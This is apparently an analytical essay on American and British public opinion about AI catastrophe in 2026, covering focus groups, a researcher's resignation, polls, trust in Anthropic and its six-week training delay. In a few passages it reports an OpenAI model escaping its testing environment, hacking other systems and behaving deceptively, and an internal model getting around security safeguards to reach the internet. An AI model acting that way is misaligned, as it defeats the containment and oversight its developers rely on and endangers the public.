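Kasperson and colleagues would have expected the break-in to cause wider alarm, because a small accident can disturb people a great deal if it suggests that nobody has the system under control. It may have failed to do so partly because nobody was hurt and there was nothing to film. Reporters also had to explain agents, evaluations and Hugging Face before they could start the story, and the full extent of the incident only came out over the following weeks. A good podcast host could have explained the background. The best evidence on what might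 have happened if one had comes from a firm that was testing messages about AI at the time.

### When a story replaced the executives' warnings

Engagious held its focus groups in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. They were dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to a script to show their response to each part. The script started with problems people already recognised, such as threats to jobs and children, to win their trust before moving on to catastrophe and then regulation.

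In July, the case participants heard for worrying about catastrophe relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run companies that make the technology. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed testing environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. The firm reported that this had a sizable persuasive effect. Many participants were horrified and no longer dismissed warnings about the future as implausible fearmongering.

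Engagious published neither the size of the groups nor the dial scores, so "sizable" is its own judgement. Different people heard the July and August scripts, and they weren't assigned at random, so the August group may have been easier to persuade from the start. Engagious also made other changes to the script. It replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. It also began to admit that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Admitting this may have kept some people from raising it as an objection.

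Engagious also tested an optimistic script about AI, but participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. The firm considered the script's arguments weak, so the test doesn't show how persuasive the story of the break-in would be if a skilled opponent argued against it.

Making catastrophe seem plausible may not have added much support for new rules. In July, participants had already backed six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred particular measures to "more regulation" in general, while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules properly. Some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

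Even with these limits, the change of script illustrates two ways a commentator can warn people: repeating what an authority thinks, or describing something that has happened. A listener who suspects AI executives of exaggerating to sell their products can easily dismiss their warnings, but a break-in at a real company is harder to dismiss. How a host tells the story would probably matter too. The same facts could be presented as machines escaping their makers or as machines cheating in an exam, and the first sounds much more like the beginning of a catastrophe.

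### From a newspaper exclusive to the Senate

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. He was a specialist and the source of this news, not a commentator relaying it. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that he added that the people building the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all".

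The news came out through several channels at once. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, describes how Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. The same day, Joe Rogan's programme carried an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about catastrophe.

Colleagues then publicly backed Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent and wrote that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also supported the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate".

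Politicians on the left and right responded within about 48 hours. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, was already working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

By 12 September the *New York Times* had reported that Amodei had called on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Landymore notes that Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. Within five days, the public had heard from a former employee, current employees, a famous podcast, senators and three chief executives.

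Earlier resignations had received nothing like this attention. Lichtenberg compares the views of the posts in which three researchers explained why they had left:

| Researcher | Company and date | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | about 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | over 100 million within days |

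The counts cover different periods, but that is very unlikely to explain a difference of 16 to 1 with Leike or 100 to 1 with Sharma. The counts measure appearances on a screen, and one person can account for several. Lichtenberg overlooks this when he later writes of "over 100 million accounts". Many of those people may have scrolled past without reading, and others live outside the countries where pollsters were asking about AI.

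### Why this resignation and not the others?

Lichtenberg's main explanation is anger about data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that run AI. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, hardly anyone was campaigning against data centres. By Lichtenberg's account, three organisations that track opinion found that the public turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, at least 71 per cent of people in polls opposed having a data centre built locally. On this view, Coxon spoke to people who already disliked the industry.

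This is plausible but incomplete. In one poll Lichtenberg cites, 77 per cent of people worried that data centres would raise electricity prices. That worry is no reason to expect extinction, though it could make people readier to believe that AI companies are reckless. But if resentment of data centres were the main cause, Sharma's post should have done better than Leike's, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning. It did much worse. Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" was also vaguer than an accusation against two named companies, so the wording may have mattered as much as the public mood.

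Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, gives more weight to what AI had done that year. He thinks the break-in at Hugging Face and mathematical breakthroughs such as OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, made people outside the industry wonder whether they should care about AI. That seems to conflict with the focus groups, where most people had not heard of the break-in. Both could be right if journalists, podcast hosts and politicians had heard of it. An event can affect the public indirectly, by making the people who choose the news more willing to cover the next warning.

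Luck could also have played a part. Lichtenberg notes that a post can set off an availability cascade for reasons as trivial as its timing or which accounts shared it first. He also points out that a cascade spreads true warnings as easily as false ones, so Coxon's reach doesn't make him more credible than Sharma or Hinton.

All of these explanations were offered after the event, and there are too few resignations and letters, differing in too many ways, to show which is right. Rogan's contribution can't be estimated either, because his interview came out on the same day as the *Wall Street Journal* story and Coxon's own post, and millions of people could have come across all three. Researchers could tell whether the programme made its audience more worried only if they had questioned regular listeners and similar non-listeners both before and after 8 September.

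### The case against the alarm

President Trump dismissed the warnings about extinction and continued to treat AI as an economic and technological priority, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also argued that slowing down would give China an advantage. Dismissing the warnings suggests there is little to fear, whereas the argument about China may reduce support for a pause without reducing concern. Someone can accept that stopping alone would be worse and still be frightened of AI.

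Lambert describes other critics who attacked Coxon himself, using personal details and data about his online account. Lambert thinks such attacks are useless. He considers Coxon sincere, partly because well-established researchers who knew of Coxon's plans vouched for his intentions.

Lambert does think Coxon had help with publicity. The newspaper exclusive and the Rogan interview made the day look like a well-planned campaign. He suspects Coxon also told AI safety campaign groups about his plans and asked them to spread the news, but he offers no evidence for this and calls it normal practice. He concludes that people took advantage of an opportunity, since nobody, including Coxon, seems to have expected the post to spread so far.

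A warning can be sincere even if the interview was arranged, and AI companies also give newspapers advance notice of their announcements. Coordination matters more for interpreting the view count. If campaigners had agreed to share the post, part of its early spread came from their organising rather than spontaneous public interest, though a few campaign groups could not have produced 100 million views alone.

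Lambert's objections to the warning itself are more substantial. He considers the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, and complains that people use "existential risk" to mean very different things. He also thinks that employees of the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are surrounded by people who are almost religiously intense about AI, and that this distorts their forecasts. If he is right, Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed Coxon's account less strongly than three independent witnesses would have, because they work in the same environment. But they know better than outsiders whether their company has a plan for controlling superintelligence, so the objection applies more to Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate than to what he wrote about Anthropic.

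Lambert's technical argument concerns recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI until progress becomes too fast to monitor. He accepts that AI already helps with this work, and that it will exceed human ability in more fields than mathematics and software. But people still have to make decisions and allocate computing power, and he thinks current systems remain weak in intuition and creativity. He therefore expects self-improvement to bring much smaller gains than many insiders predict. His argument gives a reason to expect slower progress, but it doesn't show where progress will stop. Slower progress would still reduce the danger if it gave people time to notice and correct failures.

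Lambert thinks AI could cause disasters, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or biological attacks, and that ignoring them just because they have not happened yet would be harmful. A biological attack could kill a very large number of people, so he is dampening concern about extinction while still treating other catastrophes as possible.

### Large numbers in the September polls

Politico's poll was one of the first to follow the resignation. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. About half believed that AI leaders who warned of human extinction meant it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Given two options, 48 per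 cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent to continue it.

Landymore's account of the poll for the website Futurism was headlined "The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI". That majority was the 63 per cent who saw at least a moderate risk, and more of them chose "moderate" than either of the two higher levels. People can think a danger is possible without being terrified of it. "Now" also implied a recent change, but neither account of the poll gives an earlier result. The headline is a small example of how an amplification station can strengthen a message by changing a few words.

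Other polls also found widespread worry. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published by 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found 38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting autonomously. Coxon's warning, about systems that their makers might be unable to control, concerned the danger that fewer people chose.

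The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters at the end of September. *US Voters Are Opposed to Superintelligent AI* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61 per cent thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

These results show that many Americans were worried in September, but not that Coxon or anyone who repeated his warning caused their worry. Politico's interviews began five days after the resignation and one day after the *New York Times* reported Amodei's call for a slowdown, so the answers could reflect either event or neither. Detecting a change requires an earlier poll with the same question, because even small differences in wording can greatly affect the answers.

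### The same questions asked before

In September, 53 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. When Quinnipiac asked the same question in March, the figure was 55 per cent, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). All of the increase therefore came before the break-in, the resignation and the chief executives' call for a slowdown. The March results had a lot to do with work, and the headline of Quinnipiac's release was about the seven in ten Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

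This is the best before-and-after comparison, and it shows no increase, but the resignation may still have had an effect. Someone can start to fear extinction without expecting chatbots to do more harm in daily life. Two national polls of typical size can also miss a change of three or four percentage points, and each point represents more than two million American adults.

Comparing answers to different poll questions would be worse than having no comparison. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey, published on 8 October, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The survey was by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. In May, a YouGov poll had put a similar figure at 71 per cent. Anyone who compared the two figures would conclude that concern fell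 during the summer, but the gap may only reflect differences in the pollsters' methods and wording.

YouGov also titled its report on a poll from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which suggests the opposite of what Quinnipiac found. But any event between two polls could have caused a rise in concern, so the title is not evidence that the resignation in particular did.

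On 10 September, YouGov (2026) asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was a realistic prospect, which is close to what Coxon had warned about. YouGov also published an article headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. "Impact" can include jobs, schools and fraud, so people could worry more about it without becoming more afraid of extinction.

By some measures, attitudes were already changing before July. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed, from 50 per cent in June 2025 to 52 per cent a year later (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 36 to 47 per cent in a year. An increase among young people this autumn could therefore have been part of an existing trend. To attribute it to Coxon,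 or to the podcasts that discussed him, a researcher would have to show that the trend sped up after 8 September.

### Liberals worry more and conservatives do not

The clearest long-term change in fear of extinction is partisan. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Too much else happened in those three years for the comparison to show the effect of one resignation.

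The gap depends heavily on the question. Early in 2026, YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race. From 29 May to 1 June, it asked whether AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports an August survey that asked about regulation. The table shows the percentage of each group who agreed.

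| Poll | Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 42 (liberals) | 45 (conservatives) | −3 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned about a technology ending the human race | 46 (Democrats) | 37 (Republicans) | 9 |
| YouGov, 29 May to 1 June | AI is advancing too quickly | 71 (Democrats) | 66 (Republicans) | 5 |
| Rutgers, August | AI needs strict regulation | 62 (Democrats) | 57 (Republicans) | 5 |
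| YouGov, 2026 | Concerned about AI ending humanity | 61 (liberals) | 44 (conservatives) | 17 |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 70 (Harris voters) | 60 (Trump voters) | 10 |
| Politico, 13 to 15 September | Pause AI development | 58 (Harris voters) | 44 (Trump voters) | 14 |
| YouGov, 18 to 21 September | AI risks are "very serious" | 53 (Democrats) | 29 (Republicans) | 24 |

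The rows are not a time series, because the questions and groups differ. Many Democrats do not call themselves liberals, for example, so a comparison by ideology will often show a wider gap than one by party. The last row also counts only the strongest answer, though strong answers don't always differ by party. Landymore reports that Harris voters and Trump voters were equally likely to think it "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity.

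Republicans and Democrats differ least on whether AI is moving too fast and whether the government should regulate it, and more on how dangerous it is. This matches the July focus groups, in which people supported rules without worrying about catastrophe. A commentator who wants conservatives to support regulation may therefore not need to persuade them that AI could cause extinction.

Rutgers also found that Republicans had overtaken Democrats in their trust in AI. In late 2024, 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44 per cent of Democrats and 56 per cent of Republicans, while the national figure had barely moved from 46 per cent. An elite cue should produce this pattern, in which large, opposite changes in the two parties hardly affect the average. Both changes had taken place before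 Coxon resigned.

The change of president is a likely cause. A Democrat was in the White House in late 2024, and Trump, who took over in January 2025, supported the industry and opposed slowing it down. His support may have made Republicans more trusting and Democrats less so. The Democrats' reaction would resemble that of Republican voters in the climate research, who became more sceptical as Democratic politicians took up the cause. But nobody has tested this for AI as Merkley and Stecula did for the climate, and liberals may simply have followed different news.

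YouGov's figure for conservatives' fear of extinction barely moved, from 45 to 44 per cent, which suggests that Trump's reassurance did not directly lower it. He may instead have prevented a rise like the one among liberals, or conservatives may not have been listening to him on this subject. Cruz, also a prominent Republican, gave the opposite cue with his "scary as hell" remark. Polling conservatives with the same question in late August and again in mid-September could have shown whether that remark had any effect.

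### Salience and legislation up to November

Before either event, people who expected extinction seldom treated AI as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, leaving only about 2 per cent who thought it likely and named AI.

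"Don't care" in Jain's title is too harsh. Someone who lists the cost of living and health care may care deeply about extinction but think it distant, or doubt that a government could prevent it. Still, the survey shows that people's concern about an issue reveals little about how high they rank it. The same question does not seem to have been asked again, so it is unknown whether the resignation moved AI up voters' lists.

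In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not rank the two, so the poll does not measure salience. Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI but few Americans thought either party was better at handling it, so a voter who was frightened of AI in November might not have known which candidate to support.

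Data centres did play a prominent role in major races before the midterm elections, according to the same article. Opponents had already blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of the year. Over the summer, Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, moved to pause or restrict new building, though both governors had previously welcomed the industry. These were among American politicians' most concrete decisions about AI in 2026, but they came before the resignation and responded to a different complaint.

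It is also unclear whether fear of catastrophe lasted. YouGov's *Do you think that the effects of AI on society will be* (2026), a single-question poll of 5 November, is too broad to settle this, because people may expect bad effects from AI without expecting a catastrophe. A repeat of Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be more useful. In Britain, the perceived risk of genetically modified food fell again as newspaper coverage declined, so a fall in concern about AI by the end of the year would not be surprising.

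In Washington, the resignation led to many statements but little legislation. Trump held a summit with AI industry leaders at the end of September, including representatives of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. Mousicos wrote on 30 October that Congress had passed no federal AI law. Seven weeks is a short time to pass a law, especially before an election, so the lack of one is weak evidence that the warning did not influence legislators. By then, Republicans and Democrats were debating how to combine safeguards with competition against China, and some of those debates could lead to laws much later.

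Far fewer people had heard of the break-in than of the resignation, but it led California to sue OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleged that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A court can examine what a company did before an attack in a way that it cannot examine a forecast of extinction. The state could therefore sue whether or not the public had heard of Hugging Face, although officials may have been more willing to do so because AI had been constantly in the news in September.

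## Whether people believe AI companies' safety claims

Unlike a court, people who only follow the news can't make a company like OpenAI hand over its records, so they mostly have to decide whether to take its word that its safeguards work. Research on other hazards suggests that companies lose this kind of trust more easily than they gain it. In November 2026, a public dispute over Anthropic gave people reasons to trust the company less and then, twelve days later, a possible reason to trust it more.

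### Easier to lose than to gain

The psychologist Paul Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, argued that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. His evidence came from college students, who rated how much invented news items about a nuclear power plant in their community would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

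Slovic gave several reasons for the asymmetry. An accident or a lie happens on a particular day and makes a story, unlike a year in which nothing goes wrong. People also find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Those who distrust a company tend to avoid it or interpret its actions in the worst light, so they seldom learn anything that would change their minds. In a later essay, *The Psychology of Risk* (2010), he stressed that trust affects how large a risk seems, so people who lose trust in a company may also become more concerned about the risks it poses.

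The students were only predicting how they would react to made-up events. The comparison may also have been unfair, because it is hard to say how good a piece of news must be to match a given lie.

Later studies found the same asymmetry, but with limits. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news, but people's existing beliefs about the food also influenced how they took the news. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) similarly reports, from two surveys, that people's general trust in an industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. People who already trust a company may therefore discount a scandal, while those who distrust it may dismiss any reassurance. This could help explain why trust in food safety institutions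 did not fall during the GM food alarm of 1999.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has presented itself since its founding as the AI company that takes safety most seriously. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

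The day before, the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to appeal to investors, employees and the public.

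*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' three charges against Anthropic. They said the company had pitched self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. They also said that in February it had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require, by dropping its commitments to pause even if competitors did not pause. The charge about the policy is the easiest to check, because the company publishes the document. The organisers' statement also claimed that Anthropic is trying to "amass power", but outsiders can only infer the company's motives.

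More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Soares and Yampolskiy, the psychologist Steven Pinker, three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal, law professors, novelists, a podcast host, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. This variety made the statement newsworthy, but a novelist or a mathematician usually knows no more about Anthropic's internal safeguards than other people who follow the news.

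Soares argued the case in more detail the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He was unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he was confident that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that created the race, and he thought Anthropic was failing in that duty. He also complained that Amodei changed the subject when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans.

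Some critics who care more about present harms distrust Anthropic for a different reason. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that in changing its safety policy, the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thought it had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing chatbots.

### A six-week delay

Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. He said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training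 of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

He also defended Anthropic's strategy. He argued that the size of the danger depends on how carefully people build AI, and that a careful company at the front of the field can lead others to copy its practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He conceded that being ahead also speeds up the whole field and that Anthropic had made many mistakes,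 but said it had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

OpenAI had also delayed training in September, after one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On the same day that Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's chief executive and president published one proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

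The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of Anthropic's measures. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thought this was a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research would continue during the delay. If the company kept to the 14-day wait throughout the coming acceleration in AI progress, the wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

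Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm the project's estimates.

The delay's stated purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal, and six weeks of that work might still be useful even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without it. But if the forecast is right, anyone who took the headlines to mean that AI progress would stop for six weeks overestimated the delay's effect on progress more than tenfold.

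### Caution, marketing or too little

Newsletter writers had been arguing for months about how seriously to take AI companies' warnings. In *The AI safety vibe shift*, published in his newsletter *Platformer* in September, Newton (2026) argued that readers should take such warnings from OpenAI seriously. He admitted that AI companies are "flawed messengers" whom critics can reasonably accuse of marketing. He also disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a possible conflict of interest.

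The blogger Rod Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, saw Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown as marketing. He wrote that Anthropic already had a marketing department, called "existential risk", and that talk of slowing the frontier worked like a moat against competitors. Thompson (2026) had offered a third interpretation in June in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published in his business newsletter *Stratechery*. He argued that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. On this view the company can be both sincere and self-serving, so evidence that Amodei means what he says would not answer the criticism.

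Some people saw the delay as a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work.

Others thought it was too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported several of Amodei's proposals and agreed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company. But he called the standard it sets for the rest of the industry "woefully inadequate". Lifland wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments sought an international agreement. Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model*, a comparison of news coverage, cites a *Common Dreams* report in which Senator Sanders and Representative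 Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI. It also cites the broadcaster CNA, which pointed out that Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter than the one Amodei recommends.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Semblen lists eight outlets that reported the rise and seven in whose coverage it found no mention of it. Mentioning the rise makes the delay look more like a sales pitch and less like a sacrifice. The rise is weak evidence for either view, because other news could have moved the shares and investors might also value a company that really is careful.

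### How motives change the meaning of a warning

Warnings from AI companies are ambiguous because the companies sell the technology they warn about. A warning could put off customers and invite regulation, so people may see it as an admission against the company's interest. But it could also make the product seem powerful or lead to rules that hurt smaller competitors, as Merchant and Andreessen argued in 2023.

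*A Psychological Approach to Understanding* (Eiser and White, 2005) summarises more than 50 years of research as showing that people trust those who seem knowledgeable, similar to themselves and honest. Few people doubt that Anthropic's staff know a lot about AI, so trust in the company probably depends more on whether it seems to share the public's interests and tell the truth. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams found that a criminal was more persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power than for giving them less.

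People who think an AI company's warning goes against its interest should become more worried about AI and more willing to believe the company when it says a model is safe. If they think the warning is marketing, they should discount both it and the reassurance.

Many signers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* believed what Anthropic said about the danger of AI but not what it said about its own safety. These views are compatible, because a company can describe a hazard honestly and still handle it badly. A commentator who persuades an audience of both views would raise concern about AI and lower trust in the company. About half of Americans told Politico in September that AI leaders meant their warnings about extinction, but that figure does not show how many believed the same leaders' safety claims.

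Slovic's finding about the citizens' board suggests that outside control would increase trust more than a delay that Anthropic chose and can end at any time. Amodei acknowledged part of this problem in September, when he said that, despite the length of Anthropic's safety reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). His November proposals would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees and let the government block dangerous training. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators, but only a legislature can give outsiders a power like that of the citizens' board.

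### Trust in companies and regulators

Gallup, Quinnipiac and Annenberg all asked Americans in 2026 about businesses' use of AI or the government's regulation of it. The table gives percentages.

| Poll | View | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, all adults | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly | 31 | 27 |
| Gallup, aged 18 to 29 | Same | 30 | 20 |
| Gallup, Republicans | Same | 41 | 35 |
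| Quinnipiac | Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | largely the same | 76 |
| Quinnipiac | The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69 | 74 |
| Annenberg | The government has done too little to regulate AI | – | 65 |

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes the overall fall in trust as slight. The fall ended two years of gradual improvement, but trust was still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Trust fell much more among young adults, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Gallup asked about businesses in general, so the answers cover a bank that uses a chatbot as well as the company that built it. This may be why Gallup found Republicans' trust falling while the Rutgers surveys found them growing more confident in AI itself, though the surveys also covered different periods.

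The five-point rise in the Quinnipiac University Poll is about the smallest change that two polls of that size can reliably detect. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey from February and March in which 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. Even 43 per cent of people who expected AI to be very good for the country agreed. Quinnipiac's March figure is nine points higher than Annenberg's, perhaps because Annenberg also let people answer that there was too much regulation or about the right amount.

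Neither question measures trust in the government as a regulator. Someone who says the government has done too little may trust it to do more, or may have lost confidence in it.

No data link changes in trust to commentators. None of these published results compares people who follow a particular host or columnist with similar people who do not. The surveys also predate Coxon's resignation and the November dispute, so they cannot show the effect of either. No pollster appears to have asked the same question about Anthropic before and after 18 November.

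The companies' conduct could explain some of the fall in trust. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a report that also highlighted military work by companies that had once broadly prohibited it. But few people read a company's safety policy, so most of those who know about a broken pledge probably heard about it from a journalist or a host. Worry about jobs may also have contributed. Among adults under 30, whose trust fell by ten points, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent in the same year.

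## How to measure a commentator's effect

The polls on trust in AI companies cannot isolate a commentator's effect. To do that, a study needs a sound measure of opinion, a record of what the commentator said, and evidence of who heard it. It also has to compare those people with similar people who didn't hear it.

### What questions about extinction measure

Jain reported that 27 per cent of registered voters in The Argument's mid-2026 poll thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Seven months earlier, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) had found that 53 per cent of adults thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity". Fear almost certainly did not halve in those seven months, since other polls found that Americans' views of AI had become more negative or stayed much the same.

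Several differences between the two polls could have produced the gap. Yahoo/YouGov asked about "some point in the future", which has no end date, and offered no "not sure" option. Its question came after 22 others about AI, including several about romantic relationships with chatbots. "Destroy" is also looser than "extinct", and someone who expects AI to ruin art and friendship might agree with it.

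Some people also seem to have agreed with whatever sounded plausible. In the same list of predictions, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Those figures add up to 124 per cent, so at least 24 per cent called both likely.

YouGov tested some of these problems in April 2023. It first asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. Readers objected that the previous two questions could have frightened people, because one was about AI overtaking human intelligence and the other mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov then questioned another 1,000 people, beginning with human extinction from any cause, listing AI beside eight other possible causes, and moving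 the question about risks later. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. Again, 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned.

That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once, and one change could have cancelled out another. Results did differ on a second question, about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 69 per cent in the first poll and 61 per cent among people who saw the same wording in the second, perhaps because the first poll came soon after the open letter calling for a pause. Two other wordings, assigned at random in the second poll, got 57 and 60 per cent. With only about 330 people per wording, such small differences between wordings could easily be chance.

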